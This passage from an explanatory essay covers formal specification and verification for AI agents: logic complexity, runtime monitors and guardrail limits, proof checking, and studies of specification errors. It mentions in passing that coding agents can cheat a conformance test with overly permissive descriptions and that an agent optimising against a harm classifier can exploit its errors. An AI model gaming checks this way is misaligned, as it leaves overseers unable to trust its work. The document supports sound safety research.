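| LTL | "This file is never exposed" | satisfiability, or checking a finite system | PSPACE-complete |
| | | synthesis | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic | "Every backup is encrypted", however many there are | proof search | undecidable, but a search finds any proof that exists |
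| First-order temporal logic | "Once a file is a backup, it is never exposed" | proof search | undecidable, and no proof system covers every valid formula |
| HyperLTL | "The secret file does not influence the agent's messages" | checking a finite system | decidable, but exponentially harder with each switch between "every run" and "some run" |
| | | satisfiability, or synthesis | undecidable |
| Higher-order logic, dependent types | "No copy of a copy of the database is exposed", at any depth | proof search | undecidable |
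| | | proof checking | mechanical |

The languages don't form a perfect ladder. HyperLTL, for example, can compare runs but has no variables for files.

### Why synthesis is harder than checking

Some formulas are satisfiable even though no agent can guarantee them. Suppose the agent must send a report exactly when the server is about to crash, which is written G (Reported ↔ X Crash). Many traces satisfy this formula, but an agent would have to foresee every crash to guarantee it. In synthesis, each action can depend only on the past and has to be right for every possible future.

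To check a finite system against an LTL formula, a program can translate the formula's negation into an automaton and look for a run of the system that the automaton accepts. This automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that it may have several possible next states and accepts a run if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. For example, one choice may assume that the file will be exposed later. The search can follow the run to check that assumption, and a single bad run is enough to show that the system violates the formula.

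In synthesis, a guess that suits one future can fail in another, so the program first makes the automaton deterministic, meaning that each input leads to exactly one next state. It then treats the result as a game between the agent and its surroundings. According to *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), the double exponential arises because the nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the deterministic one exponentially larger again. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) calls both increases unavoidable. The reason is that an LTL formula can encode the computations of a very powerful kind of Turing machine, and deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is 2EXPTIME-complete.

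A limit on the agent's memory would make synthesis easier, because a program could guess an agent within the limit and check it. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this method and explains that it fails for LTL in general. Engineers can still choose a limit and raise it step by step if no agent within it works.

Finite runs are also easier to handle, because the automata for LTLf are often small in practice, although their worst-case size is doubly exponential. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) describes LTLf synthesis as one of the field's two major successes.

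### Quantifiers and time together

First-order logic can describe any number of files, but whether a formula has a proof is undecidable in general. Some restrictions on the formulas make the question decidable, and Artale and colleagues collected several in 2025. They classify validity, which is truth in every structure. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so the class names have the prefix "co".

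With a single variable, validity is no harder to check than in propositional logic. With two variables and counting phrases such as "at least three", it is coNEXPTIME-complete. In the guarded fragment, where every quantifier needs an atomic condition that contains all the variables involved, validity is 2EXPTIME-complete, and adding counting makes it undecidable. Even the two-variable fragment becomes undecidable if it allows descriptions with a free variable, such as "the key of x", because they define functions that an author can nest, as in "the key of the key of x".

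Temporal operators add a further difficulty. First-order logic with only one-place predicates is decidable, but the corresponding fragment of almost every standard modal logic is not. The usual remedy is the "monodic" restriction, under which a temporal or modal operator may govern a formula with at most one free variable. The office agent's constraint passes, since G ¬Exposed(x) has only x free. A rule that a copy never shares a server with its original would fail:

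∀x ∀y (CopyOf(x, y) → G ¬SameServer(x, y))

The non-temporal part must also stay within a decidable fragment, because monodic formulas otherwise include all of first-order logic. Under both restrictions, the logics that Artale and colleagues study are decidable in at most doubly exponential time if the formulas contain no non-rigid terms or counting.

### What "the backup" costs

Most specifications for an agent need non-rigid terms, because "the backup" can refer to different files at different times. In 2024, Artale and colleagues studied how much computation such terms require in description logics, which are restricted first-order languages for knowledge bases. They showed that allowing terms to refer to nothing adds little computation, because a program can replace descriptions and possibly empty names with names that always denote something in polynomial time. Allowing a term's referent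 to change can add a lot.

| Logic with non-rigid descriptions | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| The knowledge of one or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| The knowledge of two or more agents, with background axioms that hold in every situation | undecidable |
| Time, with "next" as the only operator and no background axioms | EXPTIME-complete |
| Time, with "eventually", on finite traces where new objects can appear | decidable, but Ackermann-hard |
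| Time, with "eventually", on finite traces with a fixed domain | undecidable |
| Time, with "eventually", on infinite traces | undecidable |

The logic in the top row covers reports such as whether an agent knows that the backup is encrypted, and reasoning in it is no harder with non-rigid names than with no names at all. Reasoning becomes harder when "always" is combined with "the backup", as constraints require. The 2025 paper extends the results to the two-variable fragment with counting and to the guarded fragment. For the logics of knowledge and time, the choice among these fragments affects computational complexity but not whether the logic is decidable.

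The difficulty comes from the words "exactly one", because they allow a formula to count. Suppose that at each moment "the newcomer" denotes exactly one file, which is not yet in the archive, and that this formula is true:

∀x (X Archived(x) ↔ (Archived(x) ∨ x = the newcomer))

The archive then gains exactly one file at the next step. A similar formula requires the removal of one file, and "no file is archived" tests for zero. With two such archives, the specification describes a two-counter machine, and Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can carry out any computation. An author can therefore write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

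A rigid name couldn't do this. It denotes the same file at every moment, so it can add only that file.

The Ackermann-hard row has a similar explanation. If new files can appear at any time, the formula no longer controls the counters exactly. Artale and colleagues encode the machine's computation backwards, so new files appearing corresponds to counters dropping spontaneously. It is decidable whether such a "lossy" machine reaches a given state.

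The proof of decidability summarises each state as a list of numbers, one for each type of object. By Dickson's lemma, any infinite sequence of such lists contains one that is at least as large in every place as some earlier one. This leads to a computable but enormous limit on how long a satisfying trace needs to be. The time needed can outgrow every primitive recursive function, which is roughly any function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The standard example of such growth is the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits.

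A program can still evaluate "the backup" on a finite log by looking up which file fits the description in each state. The undecidability results concern reasoning about all possible runs with any number of files. They give specification writers another reason to use a permanent identifier for a backup where they can, since a rigid name avoids this source of undecidability.

### Conditions that compare runs

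A condition on single runs cannot express the requirement that the contents of a secret file not influence an agent's messages. An agent that always sends "0" reveals nothing about the file, and neither does one that always sends "1", so the condition must allow the runs of both. It must then also allow an agent that sends "0" or "1" depending on a secret bit in the file, because each of that agent's runs could also have come from one of the first two agents.

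Conditions that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. HyperLTL, the subject of a survey by Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds variables for runs to LTL:

∀π ∀π′ ((Request_π ↔ Request_π′) → G (Sent_π ↔ Sent_π′))

One condition requires any two runs that start from the same request to send the same messages. This is too strict for most language models, which choose their words partly at random and would violate it without leaking anything. A weaker condition requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret input of one with the request and messages of the other. An observer who sees the messages then cannot rule out any secret.

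The weaker condition switches from "for every run" to "there is a run", which makes checking harder. Finkbeiner reports that checking a finite system against the strict condition takes logarithmic memory in the size of the system, while the weaker one takes polynomial memory, and each further switch adds an exponential. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete without switches, as in LTL. Finkbeiner and Hahn showed in *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) that it is undecidable for formulas that start with "for every run there is a run". *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* (2023) adds that no search, even with unlimited time, is guaranteed to detect every satisfiable formula or every unsatisfiable one.

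Synthesis is undecidable even for formulas with two "for every run" quantifiers, because such formulas can express the problem of designing several agents that each see only part of the situation, which was already known to be undecidable. Monitoring is awkward too, because a violation may involve an earlier run. A monitor therefore has to store earlier runs, or equivalent information about them, and compare each new run with them.

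Barke and Murali list a rule of this type for AI agents: the output must not depend on material from a source marked as possible junk. They did not find this rule in the agent literature they surveyed.

### Chains of copies

Suppose the company wants to protect the database's copies, their copies, and so on. Let db name the database. Higher-order logic can define the files in question because it has variables for properties:

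∀P ((P(db) ∧ ∀y ∀z ((P(y) ∧ CopyOf(z, y)) → P(z))) → P(x))

The formula is true of x if x has every property that belongs to the database and passes from each file to its copies. One such property is being the database or a finite number of copying steps away from it. The formula is therefore true of exactly the files in the chain.

First-order logic can't define this set because of the compactness theorem. By this theorem, a set of first-order sentences is satisfiable if every finite part of it is. Suppose a first-order formula φ(c) meant that c is some finite number of steps from the database. Add the sentences "c is not 0 steps away", "c is not 1 step away", "c is not 2 steps away", and so on. Any finite number of these can be true together with φ(c), because c can be further down the chain. By compactness, all of them could then be true together with φ(c), which is a contradiction because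 φ(c) puts c at a finite distance and the added sentences rule out every finite distance.

Higher-order logic, under its standard semantics, has no proof system that covers every valid formula. A proof assistant such as Lean uses a fixed set of rules. A search will eventually find any proof those rules allow, but some true statements have no such proof.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

So far the system under test has been either finite or a description in logic, but it could also be an arbitrary program. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

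"Exposes the backup" is a property of this kind. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program has it. To test whether a program H halts, we could write a new program that runs H in isolation and then publishes the backup. The new program exposes the backup if and only if H halts, so the algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

One might conclude that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe, but this doesn't follow. The theorem is about a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. The following are all still possible:

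- proving that one particular program is safe
- accepting only programs that an algorithm can show to be safe, and rejecting some safe ones along with all the unsafe ones
- restricting programs to a simpler language, or to a fixed number of states
- asking only about the first million steps
- watching the program as it runs and stopping it in time

One pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps on numbers of fixed precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't make it impossible to decide what the network computes. In practice, though, there are far too many possible inputs to check one by one. The theorem does apply to an agent that can write and run any code with unlimited memory.

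### What a monitor can enforce

In the 1980s, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider distinguished two types of property of infinite traces:

- In a safety property, every violation happens at some definite point. Each violating trace has a finite beginning, a "bad prefix", after which no continuation can satisfy the property.
- In a liveness property, it is never too late. Every finite beginning has a continuation that satisfies the property.

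G ¬Exposed(b) is a safety property, and F Backup(b) is a liveness property. These terms don't match everyday usage, since "the fire alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property and "nobody ever makes a backup" is a safety property. Adding a deadline to an "eventually" property makes it a safety property. For example, "b is a backup within 100 steps" is permanently violated if b is not a backup by step 100.

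Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of traces without a bad prefix, and let L be the set of traces that satisfy P or have a bad prefix. A trace is in both sets exactly when it satisfies P. S is a safety property because any trace outside it has a bad prefix. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be extended to a trace in L. If the beginning is already bad, every continuation is in L, and otherwise some continuation satisfies P. For example, ¬Exposed(b) U Backup(b) combines the safety property "no exposure before the first backup" with the liveness property "eventually a backup".

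Some monitors see each action before it happens and can intervene only by stopping the run. Such a monitor should be sound, meaning that no run it lets through violates the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never stops a run that would have satisfied the policy.

Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some trace violates it without having a bad prefix, so at every step the run could still continue in a way that satisfies the policy. A transparent monitor therefore has to allow every action in the trace. The whole violating trace then takes place, so the monitor isn't sound.

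Monitors with more powers can enforce more specifications. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes "edit automata", which can also suppress an agent's actions or insert new ones. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the confirmation arrives, then release both.

For AI agents, much of this extra power disappears. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers guardrails that must allow or block each tool call before it takes effect. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the guardrail allows a payment, it cannot take it back when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed. Ray proves that such a guardrail can enforce only safety properties, and that letting it replace one action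 with another doesn't enable it to enforce any more properties. Anyone who needs a liveness property, such as the goal that a backup should eventually exist, has to give it a deadline or rely on the agent itself to satisfy it.

### Letting the untrusted side search

Undecidability makes proofs hard to find, but a finished proof is easy to check even in a very expressive language. The usual way to handle the trade-off is therefore to have the untrusted agent search for a proof, by any method including guesswork, while the trusted side only checks it, as in Proof-Carrying Contracts. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker decides only whether the proof is correct, not whether the action is safe. It rejects every action without a correct proof, including some that are safe.

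If no proof arrives, the trusted side learns very little, because there may be no proof or the agent may have failed to find one. The trusted side also can't calculate how long a proof might need to be. If a program could compute a length limit for each statement, such that every provable statement had a proof within its limit, another program could decide which statements are provable by checking every proof up to that limit.

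The method also helps with conditions that compare runs. To verify that every run has a matching one, someone can supply a strategy for constructing the match step by step, and a program can check the strategy. Finkbeiner notes that a strategy may fail even when a match always exists, because it can use only the past of the run it has to match. Extra variables with information about that run's future can remove this limitation.

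### Where current languages for agents stand

Ray's guardrails check each tool call with an automaton that can store data such as account numbers and keep a separate counter for each recipient. LTL can do neither, but it can state liveness properties, which these guardrails cannot enforce. One of Ray's rules limits what an agent may transfer to recipient k on day w:

spent(k, w) + amount ≤ cap

The guardrail needs to make only one automaton move per tool call. Ray also asks whether a program can detect a trivial policy, such as one that nothing could ever violate. This is undecidable for policies with two counters that can go both up and down, since these again amount to Minsky's machine. If the counters only go up and each recipient's counter is independent of the others, as with spending caps and rate limits, the problem is in PSPACE.

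The automaton can't determine whether an e-mail contains personal data, so a classifier has to supply that fact, and Ray's guarantee then holds only relative to the classifier's answers. For any given rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false alarms for all rules that use the same information. This limit assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next, which is often untrue.

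Other tools translate rules into formulas for a solver. Among the systems that Ray lists, one controls an agent's privileges in this way and another enforces temporal constraints. Barke and Murali give a rule that suits a solver well: when an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's permissions must be a subset of its own. The solver looks for a request r that breaks the rule:

Allowed(subagent, r) ∧ ¬Allowed(parent, r)

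If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the rule holds for every possible request, even if there are infinitely many. Such tools are reliable only within the theories that the solver can decide. A rule that multiplies unknown whole numbers, for instance, falls outside these theories, so the solver may run out of time or return "unknown". The formula also can't express where information came from, because it concerns permissions at one moment.

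Few studies measure what these checks achieve. In their review, Dantas and colleagues report that monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent in one study of household agents, but that the guarantees of current monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. They give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

In June 2026, Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposed a method for first-order policies. A compiler turns the policy into arithmetic in which 0 stands for "true" and any positive number for "false":

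- s = t becomes (s − t)².
- "and" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are.
- "or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is.
- "for all" becomes a sum over the columns of a table.

Take the rule that every backup is encrypted. For each file i, let bᵢ be 1 if it is a backup and eᵢ be 1 if it is encrypted, and otherwise 0. The rule means that each file has bᵢ = 0 or eᵢ = 1, so it becomes:

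Σᵢ bᵢ² × (eᵢ − 1)² = 0

If monday.db is an encrypted backup, tuesday.db is an unencrypted backup and notes.txt is not a backup, the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the rule is false. Encrypting tuesday.db brings the sum to 0.

The agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof that it has data for which the result is 0. The receiver can check the proof without repeating the computation and, in some versions, without seeing the data. The cryptography makes it extremely unlikely that a false claim will pass.

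The tables can also record the steps of a computation. In Gabbay's example, a table with only the correct entry 2² = 4 fails because the policy also requires the entries for 2¹ and 2⁰, from which 2² is computed.

"For all" covers only the finite table that comes with the action, so undecidability is not a problem. A certificate therefore can't cover files missing from the table or all future runs, and it doesn't show that the table's entries are accurate. Gabbay has not yet measured how long agents would need to produce the certificates. He points out that a certificate covers only the compiled formula, so an action can have a valid certificate even if the policy is badly chosen.

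## How can people tell whether a specification says what they meant?

Gabbay's certificates cover only the compiled formula, and every proof has the same limit. A proof can show that a system satisfies its specification, but not that the specification says what its author meant, because the author's intention isn't a formula. One could write the intention down as a second formula and prove the two equivalent, but somebody would then have to judge whether the second formula matches the intention.

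Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that should sort a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order:

∀i ∀j (i < j → out(i) ≤ out(j))

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this formula, and a verifier will accept a proof that it does. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

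### How a formula goes wrong

In temporal logic, a wrong formula can look almost the same as the right one. Suppose the office agent must report exactly once. On infinite traces, a correct formula is:

F Reported ∧ G (Reported → X G ¬Reported)

A plausible but mistaken attempt is:

F (Reported ∧ X G ¬Reported)

The second formula only requires that some report be the last, so it is true if the agent sends fifty reports and then stops. In the first formula, "never again" applies to every report. The mistake is one of scope, like the misplaced "not" that let an agent publish two backups.

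An author can also cover too few cases. "Once a customer asks for logging, it stays on" should be written as G (Asked → G Logging). Without the second G, the formula requires logging only while the customer is asking.

A third kind of mistake makes a formula vacuously true. For example, the rule G (Upload → X Encrypted) requires encryption right after every upload. If the storage service logs uploads as "put" and nobody has connected that word to the proposition Upload, then Upload is false in every state and every run satisfies the rule, including runs that never encrypt anything.

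### Mistakes by people who know the logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first, with 90 students from a logic course, served to collect questions. Later rounds involved 57 and 11 students from the same course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. These are the shares of wrong translations, in per cent:

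| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24 | 47 |

People made about twice as many mistakes when writing formulas as when reading them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always", as in the logging example. When reading, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought at some point that "until" doesn't require its second part to ever happen.

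Some participants wrote an extra operator, as in (G Red) U ¬Red for a red light. Under the usual definition of "until", this formula is true whenever the light is off in the first state, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable.

The 57 students all came from one university. They could check the grammar of their formulas but were not supposed to test the formulas' meaning, which they could have done with their usual software. Each researcher answered only nine questions.

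### Approving a robot's rules

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a task closer to approving a specification. They showed 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with rules in signal temporal logic for the blue team's robots. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that a plan could satisfy them and still lose. Each participant judged 30 cases from a set of 60, half of them valid.

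The average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

The rules appeared as formulas, English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, so the symbols can't be the only difficulty. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better on average, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

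Participants also leaned towards approval, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan. They found a similar but weaker pattern when they reanalysed Greenman's data on traces. In a safety review, a bias towards approval is worse than a bias towards rejection, because it leads reviewers to approve specifications that allow harm.

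The participants were new to the game and had little at stake, so the figures may not apply to professional reviewers. On the other hand, the rules had at most 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

In a follow-up paper, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, a teaching method in which people work through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, but they found no significant difference between participants who had active learning, active learning with feedback, or neither. The teaching method therefore doesn't explain why the average was higher than in 2023. Prasad (2025) describes a more targeted aid, an LTL tutor that chooses questions based on the misconceptions a learner seems to have.

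### Machine translation

Language models can write specifications in seconds, but grammatical output is no evidence that the meaning is right. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing a benchmark on which at most about a third of translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. Only eight of the 38 studies they reviewed focus on specification, compared with 15 on verification. Even eight is a generous count, since all three reviewers who later repeated part of the selection excluded the same three papers on translating English into temporal logic, because those papers don't concern agents.

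People who build benchmarks have the same trouble. According to Amster and colleagues, the creators of one benchmark for verified programs read its specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the task.

### Translating back before comparing

The obvious way to check a translation is to show a language model both the English requirement and the formal specification, and ask whether they agree. The trouble is that a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, therefore splits the job between two models:

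1. The first model reads only the specification and writes down in plain English what it guarantees.
2. The second model compares this text with the requirement, without seeing the specification, and confirms or disputes the match.

In one example, a program should remove the front element of an array, but the specification describes the array without its last element. The first model wrote that the result contains everything except the last element, and the second model detected the conflict with "front".

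To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a specification. The 362 pairs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, come from a collection of short textbook programs. The others are math competition problems stated in the proof assistants Lean 4, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq).

The unfaithful pairs were made by deliberately damaging originals, for example by negating a theorem, changing a number or replacing "for all" with "there is". All 182 damaged Dafny pairs still pass verification. With only untouched and damaged pairs, a model could score well by noticing which specifications looked edited, so Amster and colleagues added 1,029 rewrites that keep the meaning, such as ¬¬P for P. A program proved that each Dafny and Lean rewrite was equivalent to the version it replaced. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only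 rewrites that are valid whatever P is. The labels on the damaged pairs are slightly less certain, because changing a number may occasionally leave the meaning intact.

Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the method confirmed and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it disputed. The "hints" are a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. Claimcheck's second model also receives this list.

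| Language | Pairs | Single call | Single call with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 | 1,296 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 920 | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 656 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 362 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck gains 8.2 to 9.8 points over a plain single call and 4.2 to 6.0 points over a call with hints, mostly by accepting more of the faithful specifications. On Lean, it caught 88.4 per cent of unfaithful specifications, compared with 95.9 per cent for the call with hints, so it missed almost three times as many. Someone checking a safety specification would probably rather reject more faithful specifications than accept more unfaithful ones.

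Showing the first model the requirement lowered the share of unfaithful specifications caught by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. But the advantage of two steps over a single call may shrink as models improve. The main results used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call with hints came within a point of a version of claimcheck whose judge was also given the specification. In an earlier comparison on model-written, human-labelled Lean statements, the single call did better.

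The benchmark is also easier than real work. Its specifications are short, and negated theorems make up 92 per cent of the unfaithful pairs in Isabelle and 83 per cent in Rocq. And claimcheck compares a specification with the written requirement, so it can't detect a condition missing from both, such as that the flight and hotel dates must match.

### Specifications of existing code

When the software already exists, people can also compare a specification with how the software behaves. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) uses coding agents to write TLA+ specifications of systems such as databases. Each specification contains a formal description of how the code behaves and a set of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state.

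The description has to pass two tests. In the first, a program records runs of the real software and checks that the description allows them. Agents can cheat on this test by making the description too permissive. For example, if it lets a server vote for any candidate, every recorded election will fit, even though the code forbids many such votes. In the second test, a model checker searches for states that the description allows but that violate an invariant, which exposes many overly permissive descriptions.

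The invariants express the intention. The agents infer them from code, documentation, bug reports and revision history, and cite evidence for each. Textbook rules can mislead the agents. For one kind of database, the usual rule is that a server must store an entry permanently before reporting it as committed, but MongoDB has an option to report earlier for speed. The agents found this decision in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

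Cheng and colleagues applied the system to 48 projects and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to developers, who have so far confirmed 68. These confirmations are good evidence that the invariants involved match what the developers want, but they don't show whether the agents missed other invariants or mistook flaws for deliberate choices. Someone specifying a new office agent has no old code or revision history to consult.

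### English with a certificate

Another approach is to restrict the English so that a program can translate it by fixed rules. Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, built a prototype in Lean. It has a dictionary that gives each word a grammatical role and a meaning, and it translates "four is even" as follows:

1. "Even" is an adjective, and its meaning is a property of numbers.
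2. "Is" takes an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left, and applies the adjective's property to the thing.
3. "Is even" is therefore a phrase that still needs a noun phrase on its left.
4. "Four" is a noun phrase that denotes 4, so the sentence becomes the Lean statement "even 4".

Lean keeps these steps as a certificate that shows how the program interpreted each word. Gordon and Matskevich tried the prototype on descriptions from a textbook on verified programs, and it translated all of them correctly after minor changes to their wording. They argue that machine-learned translation is unsuitable for this job because it leaves no such record and gives users no precise way to correct the meaning of a single word.

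The certificate is only as reliable as the dictionary. If the dictionary defines "encrypted" as "uploaded with the encryption option on", the program's translation of "the backup is encrypted" will be correct by the dictionary, but most readers will misunderstand it. Whoever writes the dictionary also has to choose a reading of "the". An agent's instructions contain many more words than the small textbook sample.

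*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes combining restricted English with a language model. The model reads a requirement in ordinary English and lists several restricted versions, one for each way of understanding it. The user chooses one using example traces, and a separate tool translates it into LTLf.

### Example traces

Mavridou and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a rover that, once it is on a path, must keep moving and reach a traffic cone. Two possible readings are:

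- G (OnPath → F Cone): the rover must eventually reach the cone.
- G (OnPath → (OnPath U Cone)): it must also stay on the path until then.

A program can search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For example, it might find a trace in which a rover leaves the path, drives across the grass and reaches the cone. The user accepts or rejects this trace, which eliminates one reading. The program repeats the search until only one reading remains.

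This question is much easier than judging whether every plan that satisfies a specification will win a game. Even when judging whether a trace satisfies a formula, the researchers in Greenman's study showed a misconception in only four of 116 answers. However, the search can only separate the readings on the list. If none of those readings forbids driving over a flower bed, no trace will draw the user's attention to flower beds. Mavridou and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with users.

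### Vacuity checks

A vacuity check looks for parts of a formula that make no difference to the verdict. For G (Upload → X Encrypted), the program replaces X Encrypted with false and checks the system again. The new formula, G (Upload → false), means that no upload ever happens. If the system satisfies this too, X Encrypted made no difference, and the engineer should find out why no uploads appear. In the earlier example, the engineer would discover that the log uses the word "put".

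Some vacuous truths are intended, such as a rule for fires in a building that never burns, so a person has to review the warnings. A formula can also be true for a substantial reason and still be too weak. For example, a program that always returns the list 1, 2, 3 satisfies the sorting rule, and not vacuously, because the list has items to compare. To catch this mistake, a language model can try to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification. Success suggests that a condition is missing, but failure is only weak evidence that the specification is complete.

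### Two independent translations

Two people, or two AI models, can also formalise the same requirement without seeing each other's work. If a solver finds a case where the formulas differ, either somebody made a mistake or the requirement is ambiguous.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In each round of Greenman's study, for every writing question, at least one person omitted an "always", and two people who omit the same one will agree. Models with similar training data may also share errors. The second formalisation may also depend on the first. One recent system formalises a statute, translates the result back into English and formalises that translation. If the first formula omits a condition, the English version will probably omit it too, and the two formulas can agree even though both misstate the law.

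### Closer to English, or smaller?

One argument for an expressive language is that its sentences can follow the English closely, so a reader can compare the two line by line. In a small language, the author often has to encode the meaning indirectly. For instance, the PDDL author who wanted to forbid any exposure had to invent the predicate was-exposed, and a reader has to work out what it is for.

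The experiments give little evidence that resembling English is enough to make a specification easy to check. Siu's participants did no better with English text than with formulas. In earlier studies that Siu and colleagues describe, computer scientists trained in the specification language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real-world things. Greenman's students misunderstood an LTL operator that their software called "after". They seem to have done better once the teachers renamed it "next_state", which is less like ordinary English.

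Small languages don't prevent mistakes either. LTL has only a few operators, and researchers who knew it still got 28 per cent of their translations from English into LTL wrong. But programs can help find these mistakes, because equivalence is decidable in LTL, unlike in Lean. Whenever two formulas differ in meaning, a program can produce a trace that satisfies one but not the other.

None of these experiments gave readers the same requirement in a small language and a large one, so it is still unclear which is easier to read. For validation, the case for the smaller language is stronger whenever it can express the requirement without contrived predicates. A requirement about the contents of files won't fit into LTL, so its author has to rely more on examples, translation back into English and other readers.

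## Can a specification define harm and other facts about the world?

Suppose the office agent's constraint means what its author intended, so that Exposed(x) applies to a file whenever someone without authorisation can read it. A monitor can't observe that directly, so it reads the server's access settings and records Exposed(x) as true if they are public. If an intruder copies the whole disk, the settings stay the same, so the trace satisfies the constraint even though a stranger has the customers' data.

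Adding formulas can't close this gap, because formulas constrain only how symbols relate to one another. If we replace each file in a structure with a different number, and let every predicate apply to the numbers that stand for its files, exactly the same formulas remain true. The connection between Exposed(x) and events has to come from outside the logic, for example from sensors, logs and the people who decide what counts as exposure. Proof-Carrying Contracts treats this connection as two assumptions, fidelity and adequacy, which its theorems use but do not prove.

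### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the connection to the world a separate component. In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with three things:

- A world model, which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because designers can't always justify a single distribution.
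- A safety specification, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model.
- A verifier, an algorithm that calculates or estimates this number for the system in question.

For the office agent, the number might be the probability that no backup is ever exposed, with 0.99 as the minimum. Suppose the engineers know only that an upload exposes the file with a probability between 0.004 and 0.02. For a run with one upload, the probability of no exposure is then between 0.98 and 0.996. The verifier has to assume the worst case, 0.98, which is below the minimum, so it can't certify the agent.

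With a world model, a specification can restrict outcomes as well as outputs. The text of a chatbot's advice does not settle whether the advice will hurt anyone, since that depends on facts about the reader and the world. But someone still has to define "hurt" in terms of the model's states. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of doing this by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
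|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system by intuition |
| 2 | Text in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Parts that an AI system writes and people audit |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties |
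| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |

The office agent's constraints are at level 3. A rule against e-mailing personal data would be at level 4 if a classifier decided which data is personal.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute can fail once a system optimises for it. A classifier may match people's judgments of ordinary plans, but an agent that searches millions of plans can find the few that are misclassified as harmless. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification's value to have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy it completely and then has no reason to keep optimising. This limit gives the system less reason to exploit the classifier's errors but doesn't correct them.

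### What ARIA is building

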